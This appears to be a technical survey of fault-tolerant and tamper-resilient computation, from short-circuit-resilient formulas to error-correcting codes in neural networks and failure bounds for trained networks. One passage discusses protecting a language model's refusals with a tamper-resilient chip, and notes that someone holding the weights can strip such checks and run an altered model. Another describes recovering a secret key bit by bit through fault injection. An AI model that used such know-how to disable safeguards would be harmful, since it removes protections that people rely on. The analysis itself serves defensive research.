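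In some fault models, failures are random but an adversary influences how likely they are. Unger mentions one in which the adversary watches the computation and sets each gate's failure probability anywhere up to a limit. For example, the adversary might switch off the noise at a gate whose inputs are already wrong, so that a second error cannot cancel the first. Reliable computation remains possible if the limit is low enough, because the adversary controls only the probability of failure and cannot make a particular gate fail.

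### One arbitrary fault is enough

In any circuit, an adversary who controls the last gate can make the output wrong on every input by flipping the bit that the gate should output.

No circuit survives a single arbitrary fault, because an adversary can choose the last gate and make the output wrong. *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) proves this in one sentence, and the proof holds for every redundancy factor. Random faults can also hit the last gate, but only with probability ε. Neural networks have a similar weakness, since a single Byzantine neuron can ruin the output if nothing bounds the value it sends.

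A worst-case guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Theorists have assumed limits on what a faulty gate can do, assumed that no faults occur near the end of the computation, or allowed the machine to stop before finishing.

### Gates that can only repeat an input

Kleitman, Leighton and Ma (1997), in *On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates*, limited what a faulty gate can do. Their circuits consist of AND and OR gates, with NOT applied only to the original inputs. A short-circuited gate outputs the value of one of its inputs, and the opponent chooses which. Replacing an AND gate with an OR gate is one such fault. When both inputs have the same value, the gate still outputs that value, as it should, so the opponent can do harm only where the inputs differ, even at the last gate. According to Efremenko and colleagues, Kleitman, Leighton and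 Ma justified the model by noting that short circuits and broken connections are more common than other defects.

To withstand e such faults anywhere in a circuit of s gates, Kleitman and colleagues run enough copies of the circuit that most contain no fault, then combine the results with a majority circuit that itself resists short circuits. This takes on the order of e·s + e^1.58 gates. They also proved that even a circuit for the AND function needs at least on the order of e log e / log log e gates to withstand e faults. The share of faulty gates that a circuit can withstand when an opponent chooses which gates fail must therefore shrink toward zero as e grows.

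Kalai, Lewko and Rao, in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*, got around this limit by counting faults along each path of gates from an input to the output. An opponent who controls every gate on one path can make each gate repeat the one before it, so that the output copies the input. Kalai and colleagues therefore allow faults in only a certain fraction of the gates on each path.

Their simplest example computes the AND of two bits, x and y, with a tree of AND gates. A tree ten layers deep has 1,024 inputs at the bottom. The left and right turns that lead from the output gate to an input form that input's address. Inputs with more lefts than rights receive x, and all others receive y. If x = 0 and y = 1, the output should be 0. We can check this by walking down from the output gate, turning left at every working gate and following the repeated input at every short-circuited one.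 With at most four faults on the path, at least six of the ten turns go left, so the walk ends at a copy of x, which is 0. Going back up the path, each working gate receives a 0 and so outputs 0, and each short-circuited gate repeats a 0. If x = 1 and y = 0, the same argument works with right turns.

The position of the faults matters far more than their number. An opponent can short-circuit every gate in the four lowest layers (960 of the 1,023 gates) without changing the output. But five faults are enough to change the output if they form a chain from the output gate downward and each repeats its right-hand input, because every input below that chain receives y.

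### From formulas to conversations

Formulas that mix AND and OR gates need a more general method. Kalai and colleagues use a correspondence between formulas and conversations, discovered by Karchmer and Wigderson. Alice holds an input for which the formula gives 0, and Omar holds one for which it gives 1. They walk down the formula from the output to find a position where their inputs differ. At an AND gate, Alice names a branch that is 0 on her input, and at an OR gate, Omar names a branch that is 1 on his. At the bottom they reach a value that is 0 for her and 1 for him. A short-circuited gate corresponds to a message that an opponent changes in transit, and the sender can see the change. Any conversation that still works despite such changes can be translated back into a formula that still works despite short circuits.

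Kalai and colleagues protect the conversation by adding a third message, "go back", which undoes the last two moves. A speaker sends it when they notice that the walk has left the correct route. Each undisturbed message brings the walk at least one step closer to its goal, and each disturbed message sets it back by at most two. Without disturbances, the conversation needs up to 2d messages for a formula of depth d, because Alice and Omar take turns. To tolerate 2e disturbances, it needs 6e more. The 2d + 4e undisturbed messages gain at least 2d + 4e steps and the disturbed ones lose at most 4e, which leaves at least the required 2d.

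The resulting formula tolerates e short-circuited AND gates and e short-circuited OR gates on every path. An adversary may attack only one type, so the guaranteed fraction of faulty gates per path is e/(2d + 6e), which approaches 1/6 as e grows. The formula uses three-input gates because there are three possible messages. With two-input gates, the depth rises to 4d + 10e and the limit falls to 1/10. Some later papers quote 1/6 and others quote 1/10.

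The resilient formula is only polynomially larger than the original, but it can still be enormous. A formula nine layers deep has at most 512 inputs. To tolerate faults in one-twelfth of the gates on each path, the version built from three-input gates needs 36 layers, and a full tree of that depth has 3³⁶ inputs, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues (2018) proved in *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* that the best achievable fraction is 1/5. In their conversation, every message includes a pointer to the sender's last message that arrived intact, so one intact message identifies all the sender's earlier intact ones. The formula can tolerate any fraction 1/5 − δ, but each gate needs on the order of 1/δ² inputs. Ignoring constants, tolerating 19% would take gates with 10,000 inputs.

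If the opponent can change one-fifth of the messages, an attack succeeds against every conversation of moderate length. During the first two-fifths of the conversation, the opponent changes one person's messages, say Alice's, so that she seems to hold a different input. The opponent then makes some of Omar's remaining messages fit one possible input and the rest fit another, so that Alice cannot tell which one he holds. Each part of the attack changes at most one-fifth of all messages. Therefore, a formula of two-input gates that computes the parity of 1,001 bits and tolerates this fraction of faults needs at least 500 layers, whereas about 20 are enough without faults. The size of the fault-tolerant formula grows exponentially with the number of bits.

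These results concern formulas, where only one path leads from the output to each gate. In a circuit that shares intermediate results, several paths may lead to the same gate, so Alice and Omar cannot tell from their position which path they took or where to go back to. Expanding the circuit into a formula avoids the problem but can make it exponentially larger. Efremenko and colleagues found a method that adds less to the circuit's size and tolerates short circuits in 1/51 of the gates on every path, or about 2%, even when an adversary who knows the whole circuit chooses both the input and the faults.

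| Network | Inputs per gate | Tolerated fraction of each path | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, Kalai and colleagues | 2 | any below 1/10 | polynomial |
| Formula, Kalai and colleagues | 3 | any below 1/6 | polynomial |
| Formula, Braverman and colleagues | more as the fraction nears 1/5 | any below 1/5 | polynomial |
| Circuit, Efremenko and colleagues | 2 | 1/51 | s to the power of order log d |

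In the last row, s is the number of gates in the original circuit and d its depth. This growth is faster than any polynomial but slower than exponential, and Efremenko and colleagues conjecture that some circuits require it. They do not know the largest fraction that circuits can tolerate, or whether a computer can construct their resilient circuits in reasonable time.

These guarantees are all worst-case and cover an opponent who knows the complete design, but they don't cover one who can make a gate output 1 when all its inputs are 0. Someone who can write to a neural network's memory has at least that much power, since they can replace a weight with any number the format allows.

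### Trusting the last step

If corrupted gates may output anything, a proof has to restrict where they are. Gál's *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity* describes a model she developed with Mario Szegedy. The gates form levels, each feeding only the next, and the adversary may corrupt a small fixed fraction of the gates on every level.

Gál and Szegedy also loosen the requirement on the output. Their opponent may corrupt some of the input bits too, so the circuit may receive the same bits for two similar inputs. The circuit must output 1 whenever the function is 1. It must output 0 when the function is 0 on the given input and on every input that differs from it in no more than a set share of the bits. For example, suppose the function is 1 when at least 600 of 1,000 bits are 1, and the share is 5%. The circuit must output 1 for 600 or more ones and 0 for fewer than 550, but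 it may output either for 550 to 599.

Under these rules, Gál and Szegedy constructed circuits for every symmetric function, meaning one that depends only on how many inputs are 1. The number of gates is proportional to the number of inputs, as it is without faults. The basic part is a comparator, which consists of an AND gate and an OR gate that receive the same two bits and output the smaller and the larger bit, respectively. A working comparator only rearranges its bits, so one wrong input bit produces at most one wrong output bit. From one level to the next, the number of errors therefore grows by at most the number of newly corrupted gates. A few levels of comparators move nearly all the 0s into one half and nearly all the 1s into the other. The circuit repeatedly keeps the half that matters for the answer, until nearly all the remaining bits agree.

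The levels get smaller toward the output, and in this model the smallest ones contain no corrupted gates. If the opponent may corrupt one gate in a thousand at each level, a level with fewer than a thousand gates has none. Gál acknowledges that this amounts to having a constant number of perfectly reliable gates at the end, which a designer might justify by using more expensive hardware there.

The method seems unlikely to extend to all functions. Gál proves that an efficient procedure for converting any circuit into one that resists this opponent would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. The proof places the n variables of a logical formula among about n² other inputs and sets every input to 0. The opponent is allowed to alter all n variables, so if some setting of them satisfies the formula, the converted circuit must output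 1 even when the opponent has changed that setting to all zeros. Running the circuit once on all zeros would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

*Reliable Computations Based on Locally Decodable Codes* (Romashchenko, 2005) gives a construction that handles every function but needs exponentially more memory. In its model, each of many small processors stores one bit and updates it at every step using bits from a few others, while an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the processors at every step. The data stays encoded in the Hadamard code, which stores one bit for each subset of the n message bits, recording whether that subset contains an odd number of 1s. For example, the stored bits for two subsets that differ only in the third message bit together reveal that bit. All 2ⁿ stored bits can be paired this way, so corrupting a small fraction of them leaves most pairs intact.

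The construction repeats this code 2ⁿ times. Ignoring constants, ten bits of memory need about a million processors, and 100 bits need 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Against random faults, Romashchenko's construction needs only on the order of log n / log log n processors for each original processor, provided the computation takes polynomial time. Romashchenko calls the result for adversarial faults "quite weak" and leaves open whether polynomial memory would be enough. Storing data without computing on it requires only a constant-factor overhead, even against this adversary.

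Romashchenko's machine receives its input already encoded, and a decoder outside the machine decodes the result. The decoder has to be trustworthy, because one fault at its output could again change the answer.

### Stopping instead of continuing

Cryptographers who study tampering often don't try to guarantee correct output. A typical example is a chip that encrypts messages with a secret key stored in its memory. A thief can always make the chip output nonsense, but should not be able to learn the key. If the chip is unprotected, tampering makes the key easy to learn. The thief sets one bit of the key to 0 and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the bit was 1. Repeating this for each bit may reveal the whole key.

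*Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) presents a compiler that converts any circuit with memory into one that does the same job but erases its memory when it detects serious tampering. The paper proves that an attacker who tampers with the new circuit can learn nothing beyond what normal use of the original would reveal. In each clock cycle, the attacker may fix up to t wires at 0 or 1 or reverse their values. These faults can be permanent, so the attacker may eventually control every wire. The size of the circuit grows in proportion to t. If the attacker can only set wires to 0, the number of faults per cycle needs no limit.

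The main difficulty is that the tamper detector is also made of wires. If a single wire signaled that no tampering had been detected, the attacker would fix it at that value. Encoding the signal with random bits is not enough, because the attacker can first set those bits to 0. Ishai and colleagues therefore combine randomness with redundant encoding and distribute the erasing mechanism across the circuit. They compare the result to a minefield, because an attacker who changes anything will probably trigger the erasing mechanism.

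This design tolerates few faults relative to the size of the circuit. In *Securing Circuits against Constant-Rate Tampering*, Dachman-Soled and Kalai allow the attacker to change a constant fraction of all wires and memory cells each time the circuit runs. Their circuit computes its answer together with a specially structured proof that the answer is correct. Many small checkers each read a few bits of the proof and the encoded data. If the data is far from any data consistent with the answer, at least half of the checkers reject it, and a single rejection erases the memory. Because each checker has a constant size, an attacker who changes a small fraction of the wires leaves most of the checkers working.

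Even with this protection, an attacker may learn up to log₂ T bits about the secret over T runs, or about 20 bits in a million runs. Dachman-Soled and Kalai argue that many applications can tolerate this leak, since an attacker could have guessed so few bits anyway. *Tamper-Proof Circuits* (Faust, Pietrzak and Venturi, 2011) lets the attacker target every wire, but assumes that each attempt fails with some probability. Its design also requires small tamper-proof components, according to Dachman-Soled and Kalai.

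All these compilers protect a safety property, that the secret never leaks, but not liveness, or continued service. They make sabotage easier, because an attacker who wants to disable the chip only has to trigger the erasure. They also don't guarantee that every output before the erasure is correct, since the attacker can still flip the value on the output wire. Putting secrecy first may be right for a payment card, but it would be wrong for a machine that has to keep steering a vehicle.

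A compiler of this kind could partly protect a language model's refusals. Suppose it protected a chip running the model, with the weights as the secret memory. An attacker who tampered with the chip would learn nothing they couldn't learn by prompting the intact model, which refuses harmful requests. The guarantee would cover attempts to disable the refusals by tampering, but not prompts that already get past them.

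But this holds only if the attacker cannot read the memory or rewire the chip. Ishai and colleagues explain that no general compiler can protect against someone who can read every wire at once or make arbitrary changes to the whole circuit, because that person could make the circuit output everything it stores. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights already has this power. They can copy the file, remove any check that would erase it, and run the altered model on their own hardware.

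## Neural networks constructed to tolerate faulty neurons

Voting works for logic gates because working copies of a gate give identical outputs. But if every neuron adds a little random noise, three working copies of the same neuron might output 0.71, 0.73 and 0.74, and no value has a majority. A proof that faulty neurons can compute reliably therefore requires another way to represent and correct values. Most such proofs assume random faults, so their guarantees are probabilistic and do not cover tampering.

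### Groups of neurons that represent one bit

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use neurons that either fire or stay silent, and to let a group of them represent one bit, much as von Neumann's bundles do. In the 1990s, Maass proved in *On the Computational Power of Noisy Spiking Neurons* that such groups can simulate any logic circuit with arbitrarily high reliability. Spiking neurons send brief pulses, and in this model their input determines only how likely they are to fire. A group represents 1 if at least a certain share of its neurons fire within a short interval, and 0 if at most a much smaller share do.

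A simple AND gate is impossible because nothing limits how many neurons in a group fire for a 1, so one very active group can excite the next neurons as strongly as two moderately active ones. A NOR gate doesn't have this problem, since any active input silences it, and NOR gates are enough to build any circuit. The neurons can be extremely unreliable, as long as strong excitation makes them at least slightly more likely to fire than strong inhibition does.

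Lynch (2024), in *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks*, calculates how many neurons must represent each concept in a network that recognizes a whole from its parts. Suppose each concept has four parts, each part has four parts of its own, and so on for four levels. Suppose also that 320 neurons represent each concept, and that each neuron has a 1/32 chance of crashing at the start. When all the parts are present, Lynch's formula gives the network at most about a 2% chance of failing to recognize the top concept.

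Lynch's proof uses probability only to show that at least 233 neurons in every group are very likely to survive. The rest of the proof holds whichever neurons survive. Therefore, even in the worst case, an opponent who crashes up to 87 neurons in every group cannot prevent recognition. To tolerate these failures, the neurons have to fire when they receive only 73% of the full input, so the network may also respond when only three of the four parts are present.

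### A theorem for neurons with continuous outputs

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, the revised version of their paper, allow continuous outputs and two kinds of fault at once. Each synapse, or connection into a neuron, fails with probability p and then transmits 0. Each neuron's output also contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and no neuron may have more than a fixed number of synapses. The theorem states that there are thresholds p₀ and σ₀, both above zero, with the following property. If p is below p₀ and σ is below σ₀, a network made only of faulty neurons can compute any logical formula of N gates with an error probability of at most ε, using

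O(N polylog(N/ε))

neurons. Here ε is the permitted error of the whole computation, not the failure rate of a gate, and "polylog" means some fixed power of the logarithm. The result comes out in encoded form, so reading it still takes a reliable component.

The proof uses one code against failed synapses and another against noise, and then combines them.

### Replacing the majority with a median

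For synapse failures, Zlokapa and colleagues consider neurons with the activation function ReLU(s), which returns s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. A faulty neuron outputs 0 with probability p (a crash fault). Three copies carry each value, and the correct value is their median. If two copies agree, the median equals their value even if the third is wrong.

The median has to come from neurons too. For inputs a, b and c, none of them negative, four neurons are enough:

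x = ReLU(a − b)
y = ReLU(c − a + x)
z = ReLU(b − c + x)
m = ReLU(a + b − c + y − z)

The value a − x is the smaller of a and b, and b + x is the larger. So y is the amount by which c exceeds the smaller value, or 0 if it doesn't, and z is the amount by which c falls short of the larger value, or 0 if it doesn't. The last neuron adjusts a + b − c by these amounts to get the median.

Suppose the correct value is 0.8 and the second copy has crashed, so that a = 0.8, b = 0 and c = 0.8. Then x = 0.8, y = 0.8 and z = 0, and the output is m = 0.8 + 0 − 0.8 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The average of the three copies would be 0.53. The median would still be 0.8 if the faulty copy gave 1,000 instead of 0.

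The four neurons can crash as well. If the neuron for x fails in this example, the output is 0. But when all three inputs agree, x, y and z are 0 anyway, so only a crash of the last neuron does any harm.

To protect one neuron, the construction runs nine copies of it, divides their outputs into three groups of three, and passes on the median of each group. Each median takes four neurons to compute, so the assembly has 9 + 3 × 4 = 21 neurons. For more protection, the designer can replace each of these neurons with its own 21-neuron assembly, and repeat this as often as necessary.

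| Levels of nesting | Copies of each value | Neurons per original neuron | Estimated error at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 9 | 441 | 0.019% |
| 3 | 27 | 9,261 | 0.0001% |

The estimates in the last column assume that each level squares the ratio of the error to the threshold, as is usual for nested codes. The error then falls much faster than the network grows, so the number of neurons needed for each original one grows only as a power of log(1/ε), though a large one, about 4.4. By the same estimate, keeping the total error of a million-neuron network to one in a million takes five levels, or about four million neurons for each original one.

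Zlokapa and colleagues found the threshold of about 3.72% by simulating the nested neuron on random inputs between −1 and 1. Below this failure rate, more nesting reduces the error. The correct output is 0 for half of the random inputs, so a crashed neuron still gives the right answer on them. The threshold could be lower in a network whose neurons are active most of the time. The same scheme built from NAND gates has a simulated threshold of 2.36%, far below the 8.9% that the best NAND formulas tolerate.

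### Why copying does not remove noise

Taking the median of three copies does little against Gaussian noise, because all three copies are slightly wrong. Averaging more copies helps only slowly. If the copies have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the sum of N copies has variance Nσ², so their average has variance σ²/N and standard deviation σ/√N. Making the noise a thousand times smaller therefore takes a million copies. By contrast, for bits that flip 1% of the time, a majority vote among seven copies brings the error rate below one in a million.

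The vote does better because a bit has only two possible values, so rounding can remove small disturbances. In an earlier version of the paper, Zlokapa and colleagues compare two noisy NAND gates whose signals should be −1 or 1. The gate that rounds its inputs before computing tolerates noise up to σ = 0.74, while the one that applies a smooth formula to the unrounded inputs tolerates only up to 0.34. Their construction for tolerating noise also restricts each neuron to a fixed list of values.

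### The grid code

The code comes from grid cells in the brain's entorhinal cortex. As a rat moves around, each grid cell fires at regularly spaced locations, and different groups of cells have different spacings. The activity of one group fits many possible locations, so it takes several groups together to identify where the rat is.

In the mathematical version, the spacings are whole numbers called moduli, no two of which share a factor. For each modulus λ, a neuron holds the phase of the encoded number x, which is the fractional part of x/λ. For example, suppose the moduli are 7, 9, 11 and 13, and the numbers 0 and 50 represent the bits 0 and 1. The phases of 50 are 0.143, 0.556, 0.545 and 0.846, and the phases of 0 are all 0. These four moduli could distinguish 9,009 whole numbers, so using only a few of those numbers leaves the rest as a safety margin.

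A NAND gate with the inputs 1 and 0 then works as follows. The network adds the phases of the two inputs, which gives the phases of 50 + 0 = 50. In general, the sum can be 0, 50 or 100. Suppose that noise has changed the phases to 0.193, 0.476, 0.645 and 0.816. For each possible sum x, the decoder calculates the score

Σ cos 2π(x/λ_j − φ_j),

where φ_j is the noisy phase for modulus λ_j. Each term is 1 if the phase fits x perfectly and −1 if it is half a turn off. The score is −0.84 for 0, 3.62 for 50 and −0.05 for 100. At the correct value all the terms reinforce one another, which physicists call constructive interference, while at the wrong values they largely cancel.

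The decoder has one output neuron for each possible sum, and only the neuron for 50 exceeds the firing threshold. Its outgoing weights set the phases of the answer for the next gate. For NAND, the neurons for 0 and 50 both set the phases of 50, and the neuron for 100 sets the phases of 0. This removes the old noise, leaving only the noise of the neurons that set the new phases. Decoding and re-encoding thus serve as a restoring stage, and the choice of outgoing weights determines which function the gate computes.

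With M moduli, the correct score grows in proportion to M, but the noise in the scores grows only in proportion to √M. The probability of decoding the wrong value therefore falls exponentially, and the number of moduli needed for an error of at most ε is roughly

M ≈ e^(βσ²) (1 + 2σ²) log(1/ε),

where β depends on the neuron's inputs and weights. Each further tenfold reduction in the error adds the same number of moduli. Zlokapa and colleagues simulated a network that multiplies two-bit numbers, using six AND gates and two XOR gates, and the number of neurons it needed followed this formula.

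### Combining the two codes

The grid code cannot reliably correct failed synapses. It also exceeds the theorem's limit on synapses, because each decoder neuron takes input from all M phases and M grows as ε shrinks. Zlokapa and colleagues solve both problems by keeping M fixed. They need only enough moduli for a NAND gate that errs less than 8.9% of the time despite noise and failed synapses. They then build Evans and Pippenger's NAND formulas from these gates to reduce the error further.

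Those formulas assume that every gate fails at the same known rate, whereas the neural gate's failure rate depends on its inputs. Zlokapa and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, since failed synapses push the output toward 0 and such biased errors are easier to correct. But Unger proved that more reliable gates can stop these formulas from working, which is a reason to doubt that argument near the limit. It would be safer to use the stricter limit of 1.19%, below which the rates may vary. That would lower p₀ and σ₀ but should keep them above zero.

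To see whether brains could work this way, Zlokapa and colleagues also simulated a NAND gate with ten moduli and 3,000 copies of each phase, numbers similar to those in the mammalian cortex. Its error rate stayed below the 8.9% limit up to a noise of about 1.4 and a synapse failure rate of about 70%, compared with roughly 0.5 and 50% in real neurons. Experiments have yet to establish whether brains compute this way. The gate needs 30,000 neurons to hold a single bit. The design also divides each average by 1 − p to make up for the missing signals, so the designer has to know the failure rate p. If the designer expects half the synapses to fail and only 40% do, the averages come out 20% too large.

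### What the theorem implies for trained networks

The theorem shows that reliable networks of faulty neurons exist, but it does not show that a given trained network is reliable. To apply the theorem, an engineer would have to convert the trained network into the protected form, and the converted network would make the same mistakes as the original.

The translation could be enormous because a formula cannot reuse intermediate results. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons would become a formula with about 10²⁷ neurons for each output. Zlokapa and colleagues argue that the polylog overhead also holds for networks that reuse intermediate results, but only if they have either failed synapses or noise, not both.

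The grid code also requires whole-number weights, which trained networks don't normally have. Phases of 0.1 and 1.1 mean the same thing, and multiplying them by 3 gives 0.3 and 3.3, which still match. Multiplying them by 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.55, which do not. An engineer could scale and round the weights, but neurons with many inputs are a more serious obstacle. If a neuron has m₀ inputs, S possible values and weights with standard deviation α, then

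β = 4π²(1 + S m₀ α²/3).

For 1,000 inputs, 256 values and α = 1, β is about 3.4 million, so even with a noise of σ = 0.01, the factor e^(βσ²) is about 10¹⁴⁶. Building everything from two-input gates avoids such a large factor, but it turns each multiplication in the trained network into a circuit of many gates, all of which need protection.

The faults must also be independent. In analog hardware, according to *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness* (2024), changes in temperature, supply voltage or a shared laser can disturb all the neurons in a layer at once. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) shows in simulations that a network's connections average out independent noise but not this shared noise. If the shared noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, adding copies can't bring the total below 0.03. The grid code tolerates shared noise somewhat better,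 because an equal shift in all phases lowers the correct score but doesn't reduce it to zero until the shift reaches a quarter turn.

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) does not assume that disturbances are independent. Its neurons output only 0 or 1 and have whole-number weights, so a disturbance must shift a neuron's input sum by at least 1/2 to change the output. Smaller disturbances leave the computation exact, even if they are correlated or drift over time, and copying every neuron widens this margin. This worst-case guarantee covers only hand-designed networks and disturbances within the margin, which an attacker who can rewrite a weight could exceed.

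### Learning the protection instead of designing it

Some networks can learn an error-correcting code from data. In *Noise Facilitation in Associative Memories of Exponential Capacity*, Karbasi, Salavati and colleagues (2014) study a memory that recalls stored patterns from damaged versions. It learns weighted sums that equal zero for every stored pattern, so a nonzero sum reveals an error. Overlapping clusters of neurons then correct the errors, and each cluster that succeeds helps its neighbors correct theirs.

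All these neurons are noisy, but below a certain noise level the final error can still be very small. Moderate noise even improved recall in a simulated network of 400 pattern neurons. Without noise, the procedure can get stuck on errors that no cluster can correct, and a random disturbance sometimes frees it. Failed attempts do no harm because the cluster returns to its previous state. The proof requires noise that never exceeds a fixed size, so that the neurons' thresholds can be set above it, which excludes Gaussian noise. The method also works only for patterns with the right kind of built-in redundancy.

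Language models are much harder to make fault-tolerant. Fiete and Chuang, who helped prove the theorem, returned to the problem with McCourt in 2026 and noted that the earlier construction was "not necessarily" efficient. McCourt and colleagues relied on training with simulated chip faults to produce the protection, instead of wiring it by hand. They measured each model's useful capacity by dividing the size of a fault-free model that performs equally well by the size of the faulty model.

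If the models protected themselves only by repetition, the useful share should keep falling toward zero as they grow. Instead, it recovers in larger models, which McCourt and colleagues take as a sign that the models learn efficient codes like the grid code. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from performance curves rather than from a code found in the weights. The experiments also kept some operations, such as normalization and the final readout, free of faults, whereas the theorem allows every neuron to be faulty. The data are consistent with the useful share either leveling off or collapsing to zero as models grow further. Testing models with 100 billion weights would take about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which McCourt and colleagues consider out of reach for universities.

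Research on analog chips does not require error to be arbitrarily small. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, found that noise generally stops accumulating after a number of layers, so a deeper network is not necessarily noisier. But even when the noise in each layer is limited, a language model can still choose a wrong token and base later tokens on it.

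Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and refine it over several rounds instead of fixing one token after another. In measurements on a cluster of 16 analog chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as ordinary language models. Further tests ruled out the explanation that the noise averages out over the rounds. The advantage seems to come from fixing each token later, when more of the surrounding text is settled. This method needs no extra copies of neurons, but it has no proven threshold below which errors become arbitrarily rare.

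## Bounding the damage when neurons fail in a trained network

One can calculate how many neurons an existing network can lose, instead of designing a network to be fault-tolerant. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui do this for feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once, from input to output. Their worst-case guarantees depend only on the number of neurons, the weights and the activation function.

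A network can tolerate the loss of neurons only if it has more than it needs. In practice networks do, because developers know the correct outputs only for their training examples and so can't identify the smallest adequate network. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call this over-provisioning. An over-provisioned network approximates its target function more closely than required. If the tolerance is ε and the intact network's error is ε′, faults may add error of up to ε − ε′.

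### A single layer

Suppose the network has one layer of neurons whose outputs y_i lie between 0 and 1, as they do with the S-shaped sigmoid activation function. The network's output is the weighted sum Σ w_i y_i. If some neurons crash, the sum loses their terms, and each term is at most w_max, the size of the largest weight. So N_fail crashes change the output by at most N_fail · w_max. Adding the original error gives a total of at most ε′ + N_fail · w_max, which stays within ε if

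N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max.

With ε = 0.10, ε′ = 0.02 and w_max = 0.01, the network tolerates any eight crashes.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that this bound is tight by constructing the worst case. Nine neurons all have the maximum weight, some input makes all nine output nearly 1, and the intact network's output for it is already 0.02 too low. If those nine crash, the error is about 0.11. Tightness means only that w_max alone can't justify a better bound, so a particular network may tolerate many more crashes. For example, if one weight is 0.05 and all the others are at most 0.001, the formula allows only one crash, but adding up the largest weights shows that any 31 neurons can crash, since 0.05 + 30 × 0.001 = 0.08.

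Adding neurons raises the number of crashes a network can tolerate, but not the share of neurons that can crash. Replacing each neuron with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original weight, lowers w_max to 0.001 and allows 80 crashes among ten times as many neurons. No one-layer network can tolerate a much larger share if its target function reaches 1 for some input. An attacker can crash the one-eighth of neurons that contribute most to the output for that input. This removes at least an eighth of the output and leaves at most 0.875 × 1.02, or about 0.89, which is more than 0.10 below the target.

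The value of ε′ is uncertain because nobody knows the target function away from the training examples. Engineers can avoid this problem by treating the intact network as the target. Then ε′ = 0, and the guarantee limits only how much the failures change the output.

### Neurons that send wrong values

A single Byzantine neuron with an unlimited signal v can push any network's output arbitrarily far from the correct value. Suppose the neuron is in the last layer and has a nonzero weight w, and the other neurons contribute R. The network then outputs R + wv, which is within ε of the correct output only if v lies in an interval of width 2ε/|w|. With w = 0.01 and ε = 0.10, the interval is 20 wide, and a value of 1,000 shifts the output by 10. Adding neurons doesn't help, because it only changes R or makes w smaller, and a larger v can make up for either.

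The same fault may do less harm in an earlier layer if the next neurons are sigmoids, because their outputs stay between 0 and 1 whatever they receive. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so ReLU neurons can pass a huge value on.

If a faulty signal can differ from the correct one by at most C, the one-layer bound becomes (ε − ε′)/(C · w_max). In the example, C = 1 still allows eight faulty neurons, but C = 10 allows none. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as the largest value a neuron can transmit, but the formula is safe only if C limits the difference, because a neuron that sends −1 instead of 1 is off by 2.

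For networks that give yes-or-no answers, Phatak and Koren proved in 1995 that protecting against every possible single fault by copying the hidden layer, the layer between input and output, takes at least three copies, as Tchernev, Mulvaney and Phatak (2005) recount. For example, suppose hidden neurons output +1 or −1, the answer is yes if their weighted sum is positive, and one neuron of weight w decides the answer because the others cancel out. With two copies, the sum for a yes should be 2w, but if one copy of the deciding neuron sticks at −1, the sum is 0, a tie. With three copies, the same fault lowers the sum from 3w to w, which still means yes. If a copy of the neuron crashes instead, the sum loses only w, so two copies are enough in this case.

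If the other neurons don't cancel exactly, one of the two answers has a smaller margin and may need more than three copies. Tchernev and colleagues derived exact lower bounds on the number of copies. The argument for three copies applies only when a single neuron decides the answer. An over-provisioned network with no such neuron may survive single faults without any copying.

### Errors that pass through many layers

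In a deep network, working neurons pass on the errors they receive. If a neuron's input sum changes by some amount, its output changes by at most K times that amount, where K is the steepest slope of the activation function, called its Lipschitz constant. For the standard sigmoid, K = 1/4.

Suppose one neuron is wrong by C. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies this error by a weight of at most w_max, so its own output changes by at most K · w_max · C. All N neurons in that layer may now be wrong in the same direction, and the following layer adds up their errors. Each later layer can therefore multiply the error by up to K · N · w_max. Summing over all faulty neurons gives El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound on the change in the output:

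E = C · w_out · Σ_l f_l · Π_(l′ > l) K (N_l′ − f_l′) w_l′

Here f_l is the number of faulty neurons in layer l, and w_out is the largest weight leading to the output. The product has one factor for each layer l′ after layer l. In each factor, N_l′ − f_l′ is the number of working neurons that can pass the error on, and w_l′ is the largest weight leading into that layer. The network tolerates the faults if E is less than ε − ε′. For crashes in a sigmoid network, C = 1. A faulty weight is no worse than an error in the neuron that receives its signal, so the formula also covers faulty weights.

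The bound soon becomes useless as networks get deeper. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 sigmoid neurons, weights up to 0.01 and signals between 0 and 1, each layer after the failure multiplies the error by up to 1,000 × 0.01 × 1/4 = 2.5, where 1/4 is the sigmoid's maximum slope.

| Layer with one faulty neuron | Bound on the change in output |
|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.063 |
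| 7 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 38 |

If faults may add no more than 0.08, the formula allows one faulty neuron in the last three layers and none in the first seven. The output should lie between 0 and 1, and it can't change by as much as the bound of 38, because the 1,000 neurons in the last layer can together shift it by at most 10. Reaching the multilayer bound would require all the weights to have their maximum size, all the errors to add up and every neuron to stay at its steepest slope. A sigmoid is that steep only near its midpoint. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui nevertheless describe this bound as tight too.

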